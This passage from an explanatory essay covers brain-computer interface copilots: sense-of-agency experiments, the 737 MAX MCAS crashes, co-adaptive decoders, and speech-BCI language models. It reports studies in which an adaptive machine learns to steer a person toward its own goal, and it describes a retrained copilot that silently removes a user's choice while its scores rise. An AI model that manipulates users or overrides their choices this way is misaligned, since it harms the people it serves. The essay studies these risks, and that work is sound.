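Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the robot's motion without realising it. If this is common among BCI users, we cannot rely on them to notice when a copilot chooses for them. Users judge by their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action, which can mislead them in two ways. A user may feel that she made a movement the machine made, which is called false ownership, or that she has lost control of a movement that followed her own signals.

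### Two accounts of the feeling

In the comparator account, the brain uses a forward model to predict what its own commands will cause, and people feel agency over an intended action when the observed result matches the prediction. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) describes this view as influential. For example, a light that comes on when you flick a switch feels like your doing, but not if it comes on while you are still reaching for the switch.

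This creates a safety problem, because the result can match the user's prediction no matter what produced it. Suppose a user wants the left cup and expects the robotic hand to reach it. If the copilot has also guessed left, the hand gets there whether her signals supplied all of the command, 40% of it or none. Her prediction comes true in every case, so she should always feel that she moved the hand. She gets a mismatch only when the copilot guesses wrong, so her sense of agency would reflect whether the copilot had guessed her goal more than who had moved the arm. If she judged only by which cup the hand reached, she would take credit for every success of the earlier copilot that scored 80% while ignoring her brain signals.

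How serious the problem is depends on which aspects of a movement the brain compares with its predictions. If it predicts the route and timing as well as the result, the user might notice when a copilot reaches the correct cup by a different path.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner held that people work out afterwards whether they caused something. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) summarises his three conditions for people to feel that they did. The person must have thought of the act just before it happened (priority), the result must fit the thought (consistency), and there must be no other apparent cause (exclusivity). A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing and sees the lights change will probably think she changed them, even if they run on a timer.

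The two accounts usually make the same predictions, but they differ when a user learns that a copilot is running and the movements look and feel exactly as before. On the comparator account, her sense of responsibility should not change, because there is no new mismatch. On Wegner's account, she should feel less responsible, because she now knows of another possible cause. The predictions also differ when a user thinks of a movement without attempting it, just before the machine makes it. She has issued no command, so there is no forward-model prediction for the movement to match, but under Wegner's conditions she may well feel that she made the movement.

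Both could be partly right. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) suggests that the comparator may explain the immediate feeling of agency but not the judgement a person makes when asked about it.

### Ratings and intentional binding

Most researchers ask participants whether an action felt like their own. Kasahara and colleagues had people rate each action from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). These ratings depend partly on what else the participants have experienced. When Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025), in *Primed Action*, repeated the same kind of muscle stimulation, their participants gave it lower ratings. The researchers attribute this to the comparison conditions, since nothing else in their experiment forced anyone to move. The same rating can therefore mean different things in different experiments, so it is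 more informative to compare ratings within an experiment than between experiments.

Patrick Haggard and colleagues introduced a less direct measure, intentional binding, in 2002. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and uses a fast-moving clock to report when each event happened. The two events tend to seem closer together when the participant pressed the key voluntarily. If a gap of 250 milliseconds (ms) seems to last 200 ms, the binding is 50 ms. The method appeals to researchers because participants don't have to judge whether they were in control.

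But binding may not measure agency. In 2012 the psychologist Marc Buehner reported that the gap also seemed shorter when a machine pressed the key and people only watched, which suggests that believing in a causal link may be enough. Kasahara and colleagues had another reason not to use binding. Their device made a finger tap a screen, and the person often pressed voluntarily a moment later, so the researchers couldn't have told which press had produced any binding.

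Bertoni and colleagues used a related measure with a man whose implant let him move his own paralysed hand. He watched a clock and reported when the hand began to move. His median report was 498 ms too early when his intention had triggered the movement, and 384 ms too early when a computer had triggered it at random. His perception of when the following sound occurred showed no such shift, so this wasn't binding in the usual sense. His reports varied by much more than the 114 ms between the two medians, so the measure can show an average difference over many trials but can't establish whether he or the computer triggered a particular movement.

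### When people claim what a machine did

Kasahara and colleagues tested whether people would still feel that they had made a movement themselves if a machine moved them slightly before they would have moved. Twelve volunteers tapped a touchscreen with one finger as soon as a target appeared, which normally took them about a quarter of a second. On each of 50 taps, electrodes on the forearm also delivered a pulse that bent the finger, at a random time from 200 ms before the target appeared to 400 ms after it. Vibrating motors masked the tingling caused by the pulses.

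Ratings averaged 1.25 out of 7 when the pulse came at the same moment as the target. They averaged 6.81 when it came about 300 ms after the target, but by then the pulse no longer saved any time. Between those timings, taps up to 80 ms earlier than people's usual reaction time averaged 5.13, and taps about 160 ms earlier averaged 1.89. One volunteer reported not noticing the stimulation on taps rated 7, though the pulse had triggered many of them before the volunteer did.

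Some of those high ratings may have been accurate, because the researchers measured the head start against each person's average reaction time, and on a quick trial the volunteer could already have been moving. A second experiment, with 12 new volunteers, gave clearer evidence that the pulse caused the taps. The pulse came 160 ms after the target, and the finger reached the screen about as fast when people relaxed as when they tried to tap. Their ratings averaged 1.1 when they relaxed and were significantly higher when they tried to tap, though still lower than for taps they made themselves while feeling only a tingle.

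The participants had decided to tap, which was the only choice the experiment gave them, and some were wrong about whether they or the machine had started the movement. Tanaka and colleagues cite later work in which muscle stimulation greatly reduced the sense of agency once the task involved a decision. The tapping experiment is good evidence that a machine can carry out a person's choice without the person noticing, but it doesn't show that a machine can make the choice unnoticed.

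In a study of a scalp BCI, people felt in control of cursor movements that their decoded brain signals had not produced. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, had 15 people move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping the left or right hand. On some trials the researchers delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds, and on others they reversed its direction. These changes generally weakened the feeling of control. But if someone imagined clasping her left hand and the decoder misread this as "right", reversing the command sent the cursor left, as she intended. When a change corrected such errors, people could feel strongly in control, and the feeling could grow as the cursor departed further from the decoded signals. Because they only imagined the movement, they had no sensation from a moving hand to conflict with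 what they saw on the screen.

Hougaard and colleagues showed people preprogrammed successes. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, a review of research on agency, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) report that this made both healthy people using a real BCI and stroke patients using a stand-in for one feel more in control and less frustrated. Such encouragement may help someone persevere with rehabilitation, but the finding also means that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that her BCI is reading her brain.

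People are much better at rejecting a movement that is plainly wrong. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, tested the man whose data Bertoni and colleagues later reanalysed. He had used his implant for two years. The decoder recognised which of four hand movements he was attempting, and electrodes on his forearm then moved his hand. A screen over the hand hid it from him and showed a virtual hand in its place. On some trials the researchers made his real hand, the virtual hand or both do the opposite of what he had attempted, and after each trial they asked whether he had felt in control.

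| Virtual hand | Real hand | Trials on which he felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | As intended | 100% |
| Opposite | As intended | 68.9% |
| As intended | Opposite | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

When the real hand and the pictured hand both did the opposite of what the participant intended, he almost always noticed. When only the real hand did, he still claimed control about half the time, because the picture showed the movement he intended. Bertoni and colleagues found that when the two hands moved differently, his answer depended partly on the timing of a slow brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement, so the same feedback could feel different from one trial to the next.

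The experiment tested one highly practised person and left out the case that matters most for the safety problem, in which the machine makes the right movement without any command from him. It also revealed a difficulty in using brain recordings to determine whether the user or the machine caused a movement. After his real hand had moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected the actual movement more than the intended one. Investigators should therefore look for a user's intention in signals from before the movement. A copilot that kept reading a user's signals during a wrong movement could count the resulting activity as evidence that the user wanted that movement.

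### When people lose the feeling of control

A copilot's correct guesses do not always feel like the user's own acts. In a study by Collier and colleagues, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robotic arm to a small can, with the robot's share of the command set at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The robot had the correct target every time, but people felt less in control as its share rose. The arm also tended to take a longer, less efficient path when people felt more in control. Most participants could detect a difference of 20 percentage points or more in the robot's share between two attempts, but not a difference of 10.

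Collier and colleagues attribute the loss to the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm moves. Suppose a user pushes the joystick straight ahead and a can is 60 degrees to the right. If she and the robot share control equally, the arm moves 30 degrees to the right of where she pushed. If the robot has full control, it moves 60 degrees to the right. She can feel which way she pushed, so she can compare the arm's movement with her push as well as check whether it reached the can. Larger angles went with lower ratings, and a computer can calculate the angle during the movement.

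A scalp BCI user has no joystick to feel, which would explain why Evans's participants claimed corrections as their own when joystick users might have noticed them. If so, the people who most need a copilot, those with noisy signals and little bodily sensation, are also the least likely to notice what it does.

Help doesn't always reduce the feeling of control. Villa and colleagues describe an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which software pulled a mouse pointer towards its target. Mild help didn't significantly change the sense of agency, but medium and strong help weakened it. Araya's participants used a BCI with three levels of help, and their ratings of control didn't differ clearly between any two levels.

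The outcome also affects people's sense of agency. Tajima and colleagues, whose work Villa and colleagues also review, used muscle stimulation that sometimes produced the right response and sometimes the wrong one. People reported more agency when the outcome was good. This fits Wegner's account well, since someone who judges afterwards can consider the outcome. It also suggests that copilot users will take too much credit for successes and disown some of their own mistakes, so developers shouldn't rely on users' memories to find out which errors the copilot made.

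There is far less evidence about tools that help people think. Villa and colleagues screened 434 papers for studies of agency in tools that improve memory, attention or decisions, and found none that met their criteria. They had to include related fields to find the 27 papers they reviewed. They also analysed EEG recordings from 27 people who played a risk-taking card game and sometimes believed an AI was helping them. Two brain rhythms changed with this belief, and Villa and colleagues propose using them to track the sense of agency continuously. But a measure that follows what people believe can't show whether the belief is true, so researchers would still need a record of what the machine did.

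### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of automated help that users didn't know about is MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX. When a sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, MCAS lowered it by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The program followed fixed rules and didn't use machine learning. Boeing added it to make the plane handle like earlier 737s, but left it out of the pilots' manuals.

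On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly set off MCAS. The captain raised the nose more than twenty times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing information about MCAS among the contributing causes.

The Lion Air pilots did not mistake the machine's actions for their own. They could tell that something was working against them, but noticing a mismatch isn't enough to identify its cause. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. Their captain blamed the speed trim system, an older program he knew about that also moves the stabiliser, and reported that it was running in the wrong direction. That crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely.

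The 737 already had two large wheels beside the pilots' knees that showed when the machine was acting, by turning noisily whenever the stabiliser moved. They did not show which program was moving it or why. Information alone was also not enough. After the first crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines how to respond. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, although its crew had cut the power to the motor as instructed.

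### Signals, dials and delays

A copilot's signal should therefore show what the machine is trying to do, for example by lighting up the cup it has selected. *Sense of Agency in Brain-Computer Interface-Controlled Lower-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* similarly argues that patients using assisted walking need to be able to see how much of a step comes from the machine and how much from their own effort.

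Such signals take up the user's attention. If Wegner is right, each one also reminds her of another possible cause, and she may start to disown movements she did choose. A light that came on whenever the copilot steadied her hand would be on most of the time, and she would soon ignore it. Designers could instead signal only when the copilot and the user disagree, but the angle that Collier and colleagues propose isn't suitable for this in a BCI, because it compares the movement with the decoded command and would also be large when the copilot correctly repaired a decoding error.

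A light that comes on when the copilot's assumptions change the choice would be better. The software can choose a cup twice, once using all its information and once using only the user's brain signals, and turn on the light if the choices differ. In the earlier example, the user would see the light after the first reading, when her signals and the copilot pointed to different cups and the arm had not moved far. Noisy signals would still cause false alarms, but far fewer than if the light came on whenever the copilot helped.

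Users could also set the amount of help themselves. Collier and colleagues gave their participants a dial for the robot's share of control, which began each attempt at 50%. In about 54% of 192 attempts the average setting stayed at or near that value, and in two-thirds the participant didn't touch the dial during the movement. About a fifth of attempts were close to full automation. People differ in how much help they want, but many accept whatever setting they are given, so the manufacturer's default matters a lot. The dial took effort even for people with two working hands. A BCI user would have to adjust it through the same decoder she needs help with, so it makes more sense to let her choose a level for each task in advance.

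Kasahara and colleagues delayed the pulse so that the tap would feel more like the volunteer's own. This restored a feeling of control, but the feeling was false because the pulse still moved the finger. Creating that false feeling can be worthwhile in training. In a later study by the same group, people who had trained with well-timed pulses still reacted about 8 ms faster after the stimulation stopped. With a copilot that might pick the wrong cup, though, a false feeling of control would remove the user's best warning, which is the sense that the action wasn't their own.

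Tanaka and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having users make the movement themselves. They applied a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex that was too weak to move the hand but was meant to make the user's own movement start sooner. The 12 participants' agency ratings didn't differ significantly between the real pulse and a sham pulse. But neither did their reaction times, so it's unclear how much the pulse helped.

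The other kind of delay gives the user time to object. The copilot lights up the cup, waits a second, and moves only if she hasn't cancelled. If she makes 300 assisted movements a day, the waits add up to five minutes. She also needs a way to cancel that doesn't depend on the decoder, such as the jaw clench Araya's participants used, but some people with ALS can't do that. A second is too long if the cup is already slipping, so the copilot would have to catch it first and notify her afterwards.

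## What happens when person and machine learn to predict each other

In the two-cup example, the copilot always started with odds of 4 to 1, and the user sent the same kind of signal on every attempt. Real users get better with practice, and many decoders and copilots also change as they collect data. The machine then has to predict a user whose behavior changes as they learn what the machine will do.

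Even without learning, two controllers that work on the same error can get in each other's way. Suppose a cursor is 1 cm to the right of its target. The user moves it 1 cm to the left. The machine has detected the same error and also moves it 1 cm to the left, so the cursor ends up 1 cm on the other side. Both now correct by 1 cm to the right, which puts the cursor back where it started. The error runs 1, −1, 1, −1 without end, although either of them alone would have removed it in one step. If the user corrects a fraction p of the error and the machine a fraction q, then after each step

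new error = (1 − p − q) × old error

If p and q are both 1, the error changes sign at every step and never shrinks. If both are one half, the cursor lands on the target. If p + q is more than 2, the error still changes sign but grows at every step.

A single controller has a similar problem if its information is late. Suppose that at each step it corrects the full error from one step earlier. An error of 1 stays at 1 for a step, because the controller hasn't reacted to it yet, and then falls to 0. The controller then corrects for the second 1, which pushes the cursor to −1. The error runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. If the controller corrects only half of the delayed error, the error settles toward 0, running 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 and so on.

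Aircraft engineers call this kind of swing pilot-induced oscillation. The nose drops, the pilot pulls back, and the aircraft responds late. She pulls harder, the nose comes up too far, and she pushes it down too late. In October 1977, the prototype space shuttle Enterprise pitched up and down and then rolled from side to side on its last test landing. Its pilot's corrections had gone out of sync with its controls, and it steadied when he eased off.

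A BCI user can't always stop the swing by easing off, because a copilot may keep correcting without her. Delay is also hard to avoid, because a decoder that averages past signals to steady a shaky cursor makes the cursor respond later.

Learning can oscillate, just as movement can. Suppose a user sends a signal of 1 for every centimetre she wants the cursor to travel, and the decoder multiplies it by 0.5. The cursor goes half as far as she wants. Before the next attempt, she learns to double her signal to 2, and the decoder doubles its multiplier to 1. The cursor now goes twice as far as she wants. If both then halve their values, they are back where they began. Each change would have worked if the other side had stayed the same.

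### Practice with a decoder that stays the same

The simplest way to avoid this is to let only the user learn. Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena tested this in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (2009). They recorded from the same neurons in monkeys' motor cortex day after day and kept the decoder constant. As the monkeys became skilled at moving a cursor, their neurons settled into a stable pattern of activity that the monkeys could readily recall. Small changes to the decoder spoiled the monkeys' control, which returned when the researchers undid the changes. The monkeys could also learn a second pattern without losing the first.

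Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, compare this kind of skill to riding a bicycle, but they also give good reasons not to rely on practice alone. Learning an unfamiliar interface can take hours or days, and more than 40% of people with upper-limb prostheses give them up, partly because they are hard to use. The signals can also change from day to day. An adaptive decoder helps with these problems, but it can't make up for signals that contain too little information. In one study of 168 beginners with a scalp BCI, 22% couldn't control it efficiently even with an adaptive decoder.

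Merel and colleagues ask whether co-adaptation can achieve anything that practice with a good fixed decoder can't. They call the user's way of turning intentions into neural activity her encoder. During co-adaptation, the user changes her encoder while the machine changes its decoder, and each pair of encoder and decoder produces some average error. Engineers who knew the error of every pair could find the best pair in advance, give the user its decoder, and leave her to learn the matching encoder. Co-adaptation can't reach a lower error than the best pair's, so it can't beat this method.

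People using a simulator in place of an implant learned encoders that matched such decoders and performed better with them, as the theory predicted. But engineers can draw the map only if they know what the user is trying to do and which patterns of activity she can learn. Merel and colleagues accept that their method could fail if engineers lack either kind of knowledge, but add that this would also make an adaptive decoder hard to design.

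*A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) reports simulations in which a user reached more efficient control, and reached it sooner, when the interface adapted than when the user had to do all the learning. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because De Santis compares co-adaptation with what the user would have managed alone, not with practice on the best possible decoder. A designer who doesn't have that decoder may still do well to let the interface adapt.

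Users can also build a lasting skill with a decoder that changes. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn cite BCI studies in which stable neural patterns formed while the decoder was changing, and others in which gradual changes helped users learn an interface that was difficult at first. In another study, people struggled when the interface changed rapidly.

### How fast a decoder should learn

In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) uses game theory to work out when adaptation becomes too fast. In her model, the user and the decoder each adapt to reduce the tracking error plus a penalty for their own effort. The decoder's effort is the overall size of its weights, and the user's is how strongly they respond to what they see. At each step, both adjust these values in the direction that lowers their own total of error and penalty,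 and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

In a one-channel version of the model with a penalty of 0.5, the distance from the final, stable values changes at each step by a factor of

1 − 2 × learning rate

Near those values, this holds for the user and the decoder separately. A rate of 0.5 gives the fastest learning. A rate of 1 gives a factor of −1, which causes the same endless swing as when two controllers each correct the full error.

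With that penalty, neither learner disturbs the other near the end. With a penalty of 0.25, they do, and a learning rate that is safe when only one learns may be unsafe when both do. Madduri's equations then imply that a learner with a rate of 0.8 will settle if the other stays still, because the factor is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. If both learn at 0.8, the largest factor is 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4, and the swings grow. This is another reason not to judge a decoder from recordings alone.

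Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues tested the model with the forearm decoder described at the start. Their paper, *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Gillam reports that Meta Reality Labs Research helped fund the work and that Amy Orsborn, one of the senior authors, advises Meta Reality Labs. Meta has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a wristband that uses similar signals.

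Fourteen people with no known motor disorders each completed 16 five-minute trials. The decoder started every trial with random weights and updated them every 20 seconds. The researchers compared slow and fast learning rates, high and low effort penalties on the decoder, and two sets of starting weights.

People tracked the target worse with the fast decoder and improved less during a trial. The researchers' estimates of the users' encoders also changed less, which suggests that the decoder was changing too quickly for people to follow. But the researchers tested only two speeds, on beginners. Madduri notes that many successful implanted BCIs have decoders that adapt rapidly, perhaps because their users are more experienced. The right speed probably depends on how fast each user learns, which designers don't know in advance.

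A high effort penalty kept the decoder's weights small, so a given muscle signal moved the cursor less, and on average people responded more strongly to compensate. Their tracking error improved by about the same amount under high and low penalties. The cursor generally moved more slowly under the high penalty, but some people worked harder and kept their speed, while others accepted a slower cursor or did a bit of both.

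So a designer can make people work harder without changing the main performance score. This could be useful in rehabilitation, where a therapist may want a patient to use a muscle that the patient can't easily tense on request. For someone who tires quickly and only wants to send a message, the extra effort would be a drawback that the score wouldn't show.

### Whether the user or the decoder has changed

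Madduri and colleagues estimated what a user had learned by fitting a straight-line relationship between what she saw on the screen and what her muscles did, over short periods in which the decoder stayed fixed. Philip Waggoner of Stanford University proves in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that such estimates can't, in general, reveal how the user herself has changed.

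Estimates of how strongly a user responds to errors are hard to interpret because the decoder affects the errors she sees. Suppose she tenses by 1 unit when the cursor is 1 cm off target, and by 2 units when it is 2 cm or more off, because 2 is as hard as she can comfortably tense. With a poor decoder, most of her errors are around 4 cm, and her estimated response is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 units per centimetre. A better decoder reduces her errors to 1 cm, and the estimate rises to 1 unit per centimetre, so she appears to respond twice as strongly even though she is following the same rule.

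The proof includes a case in which the user changes but the estimate doesn't. One user responds to two 1 cm errors with 1 unit each time. Another responds to the same errors with 1.5 units and then 0.5. The fitted line has a slope of 1 for both, so the estimate is the same for a steady user and a varying one. Someone whose responses only vary around the same average hasn't learned much, so this case matters less in practice than the case where a steady user appears to learn.

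The participants still tracked the target better in the second half of the session than in the first, which suggests they learned. The decoder can't explain the improvement, because it went back to random weights before every trial and the researchers used the same settings in both halves. But the improvement doesn't show what people were trying to minimise, which an engineer would need to know to predict how they will respond to a new decoder. Several theories about the user could fit the same data. Waggoner therefore thinks claims about predicting or shaping behaviour should be about the person and decoder together.

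He suggests adding small random changes to the decoder so researchers can separate the user's response from the effects of the loop. They could also run longer experiments in which the decoder restarts less often. Random changes are harmless in a cursor game, but they would be deliberate errors in a decoder steering someone's wheelchair, so researchers would have to keep them very small.

### A machine that steers a rational person

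A decoder and its user normally want the same thing. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when person and machine have different goals. They recruited people online for three experiments, with 20 in each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger left and right, and had to keep a rectangle on the screen as small as possible. The rectangle's height depended on their own position, h, and on a number chosen by the machine, m, which they couldn't see. The height showed the person's cost:

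person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The machine had a cost of its own:

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person does best when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, which makes her cost 0. The machine does best when both are 0. Neither can get its best result just by choosing its own number.

If the machine takes h as given, it can find its best reply by setting the slope of its cost with respect to m to zero. The slope is m − h, so the best reply is m = h, which means copying the person. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives

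person's cost = (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125

The slope is now (4/5)h − 4/25, which is zero at h = 0.2. At that value, the person's cost is 0.016 − 0.032 + 0.096 = 0.08, and the machine's is 0.02 + 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.02.

In the first experiment, Chasnov and colleagues varied how quickly the machine adjusted m. At the slowest extreme, m stayed at −0.2, where the person's best reply is also −0.2 and her cost is 0.144. At the fastest, the machine copied her immediately, and people moved towards 0.2. Fast adaptation helped the person here but harmed performance in the forearm study. One likely reason is that the fast machine in this game followed a single rule that people could learn, while the fast forearm decoder kept changing what people's muscle signals meant.

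In the second experiment, the machine tried to predict the person. It shifted m slightly between trials, measured how far she moved in response, and chose the rule that would be best if she continued to respond that way. She adapted to the new rule, and the machine measured her again. This process led to a better result for the person and a worse one for the machine, so modelling a user's reactions doesn't necessarily benefit the machine.

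The third machine did gain. It used a rule of the form m = Lh, starting with L = 1, which is copying. It used one value of L for a 20-second trial and a slightly different value for the next, compared its own costs in the two trials, and moved L in the direction that lowered its cost. It didn't need the formula for the person's cost.

To see where this leads, put m = Lh into the person's cost. The part that multiplies h is

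2/15 − (22/75)L

This is what makes it worthwhile for her to move away from zero. If L = 5/11, then (22/75) × (5/11) = 2/15 and the two terms cancel. What remains is

person's cost = (48/121)h² + 12/125

The squared term can only add to her cost, so her best reply is h = 0. Then m is also 0, and the machine's goal is fully met. The table shows a point on the way to this outcome.

| Machine's rule | Person's best reply | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
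|---|---|---|---|
| m = h | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| m = 0.8h | 0.13 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| m = (5/11)h | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

At every stage the person makes the best choice she can, but her score still ends up 20% worse overall because the machine has changed what each choice leads to. She isn't making a mistake that better information about her score would correct.

The participants behaved much as the mathematics predicts. After ten rounds their positions had moved towards zero, and the machine's cost didn't differ significantly from its optimum. However, the values of L that the machines reached still differed significantly from the predicted 5/11.

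This is good evidence that a simple learning rule can steer people, but the conditions favoured the machine. Each side chose a single number, participants couldn't see the machine's moves, and the researchers had set the participants' goal. A BCI user has her own goals and can see where the arm goes. She might also resist if she knew that the machine was comparing trials. If she moved further from zero whenever L fell, the machine could learn that lowering L worsened its own results, though she would have to accept a worse score for a while. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the machine could then take that strategy into account too, and so on without end, though they didn't see this happen.

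A device's goal could conflict with its user's without anyone intending harm. For example, an exoskeleton might learn to save its battery as well as its wearer's energy. It could help her less whenever she sped up, until walking slowly became her easiest option. She might then conclude that she prefers to walk slowly.

The same kind of mathematics can help the user. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, present a method for repeated games in which only the person knows what she is trying to minimise. An exoskeleton might use it to find the assistance that makes walking least tiring. The usual approach is to infer the person's aim from her behaviour, but they note that this problem can be hard to solve or have no single answer. Whether a machine steers its user towards her goal or away from it depends on what its makers set it to minimise,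 and she can't tell what that is from how the device moves.

### Bias that grows in the loop

A copilot with no goal except to predict its user can also lead her away from what she wants, if it learns from actions it has influenced. Take the copilot that combined odds of 4 to 1 with three readings of brain activity. Its user wants the right-hand cup 80% of the time. The copilot gives her that cup in 96% of those cases, and also in 70% of the cases when she wants the left-hand one. She therefore ends up with the right-hand cup about 91% of the time:

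0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.70 ≈ 0.91

Suppose the copilot now treats this record as evidence of what she likes. The 91 to 9 split gives odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the right-hand cup. Three readings that point to the left-hand cup favour it by 8 to 1, which was enough to overturn odds of 4 to 1 but not 10 to 1. From then on, the copilot gives her the right-hand cup every time and its predictions match its records perfectly, even though she still wants the left-hand cup one time in five.

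One retraining removed her choice, even though nothing about her had changed. A designer could prevent this by recording which cups she sent back and by letting the copilot learn her habits only from attempts in which it did not use its prior odds.

People's own judgements can shift as well. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether a briefly displayed group of faces looked happy or sad on average. They answered "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers classified the groups as sad about 65% of the time. When new participants saw the AI's answers, their judgements drifted towards "sad", more so than those of participants who saw other people's answers. Participants often underestimated the AI's influence on them. In another part of the study, an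 accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the harm came from the AI's bias rather than from taking advice.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiment covers only one round of the feedback loop. The AI learned from the first group and wasn't retrained on the answers of the people it had influenced. It turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15, a fivefold increase. If each new AI were trained on the answers of people influenced by the last one, the bias would grow from round to round if people took on more than a fifth of the AI's bias, and shrink if they took on less. This assumes that the AI always exaggerates by the same factor, which can't continue indefinitely because the share of "sad" answers can't exceed 100%.

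In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify images in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI. People kept making the AI's mistakes after the help stopped. This supports the idea that people pick up an AI's biases, but the AI in this study didn't learn from its users either. A stronger test would retrain the AI on each group's answers for several rounds and include a group that never saw its advice. Writing assistants could produce a similar loop if companies trained them on text that people had written with their help.

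### When scores rise and the user loses out

In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) calls failures of this kind neuroadaptive overfitting. The BCI's assistance adapts to its user in a way that improves a short-term score but worsens something the user cares about in the long run. In ordinary overfitting, a program learns chance patterns in its training data and does badly on new data. Neuroadaptive overfitting develops during use, because signs of success such as quick acceptance or low effort are easier to measure than what the person wants.

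The retrained copilot fits Nagarajan's description. The share of attempts in which the user takes the cup the copilot expected rises from 91% to 100%, while the share in which the user gets the cup they wanted falls from 83% to 80%. When the user wants the left-hand cup, their chance of getting it falls from 30% to zero. The original copilot would not fit Nagarajan's description, because its policy never changed. She calls it over-assistance when a fixed policy helps too much. An engineer can check for over-assistance before release, but an adaptive policy may be fine on the first day and harmful six months later.

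The long-term goal of rehabilitation is for the patient to manage without the device. Suppose a powered glove learns to close earlier because the patient then completes more grasps. Her daily score goes up, but she tries less hard, and when the therapist takes the glove off, she may grip no better than before. Nagarajan extends the worry to implants that adjust their stimulation of the brain. Such an implant could relieve a symptom today in a way that doesn't last or isn't safe.

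Her remedy is to vary the help according to how clear the user's intention is and how much a mistake would matter. A supervising program would also consider how tired the user is and what goals she or her clinician has set, and would choose one of three modes:

- Fast help acts at once. It suits clear signals and low stakes, such as a wheelchair smoothing its path along an empty corridor.
- Guarded help shows the options or limits what the machine may do. The wheelchair might slow down at a junction and light up the two routes.
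- Slow help asks for explicit confirmation, does nothing, hands back control or calls in a clinician. The wheelchair would stop at the top of a flight of stairs.

In rehabilitation, slow help can also mean giving less help, so that the patient does more of the work.

Nagarajan reports no trial of this proposal and sets no thresholds for the three modes, though a simple calculation suggests how a designer might set them. If a confirmation takes two seconds and picking up the wrong cup wastes 30, asking saves time only when the chance of a mistake is above 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%. If a mistake could send the user down the stairs, the machine should ask even when it is almost certain. This works only if the machine estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The retrained copilot would badly underestimate its uncertainty, because its records contain no sign that it has ever made a mistake. A supervising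 program that learned from the same records would probably approve the copilot's mistakes.

Fatigue is another difficulty. A tired user has the most to gain from fast help, but she is also likely to accept a wrong guess rather than make the effort to correct it. If the program treats her acceptance as approval, it will learn most from the hours when she was often too tired to correct it.

Nagarajan suggests that researchers could test the idea by varying the assistance policy while keeping the decoded brain signals the same, as in the tests of shared control suggested earlier. They would compare a fixed policy with one that maximises performance and one that accounts for uncertainty and stakes. They would also follow users over time and occasionally test them with less help. Nagarajan accepts that some users will knowingly prefer speed to fine control. Researchers would therefore have to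 ask each participant at the start which abilities and choices she most wants to keep, and judge each policy by how well it preserves them.

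## Whose words come out when a language model completes them

A copilot for a robotic arm usually has to choose between a few objects, while a speech BCI has to choose between countless sentences. Nearly all speech BCIs therefore rely on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. The language model corrects many of the decoder's mistakes, but it also biases every sentence towards what other people usually say, which is a problem for anyone who wants to say something unusual.

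### From brain signals to a sentence

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that let Pat Bennett communicate at 62 words a minute. As she tried to speak, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds the probability that she was attempting each of 39 phonemes, the sounds that make up English words. It also estimated the probability of a silence between words.

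A search program then looks for the sentence that best explains these estimates. It can't try every sentence, so it keeps a list of promising beginnings, extends each one with possible next words, and drops the ones that score badly. In its simplest form, the score is

score = log(fit to the signals) + w × log(probability in ordinary English)

The fit comes from the phoneme estimates, and the probability comes from the language model. Bennett's model had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and calculated each word's probability from the two words before it. The weight w sets how much this probability counts, and at w = 0 the result depends only on the signals.

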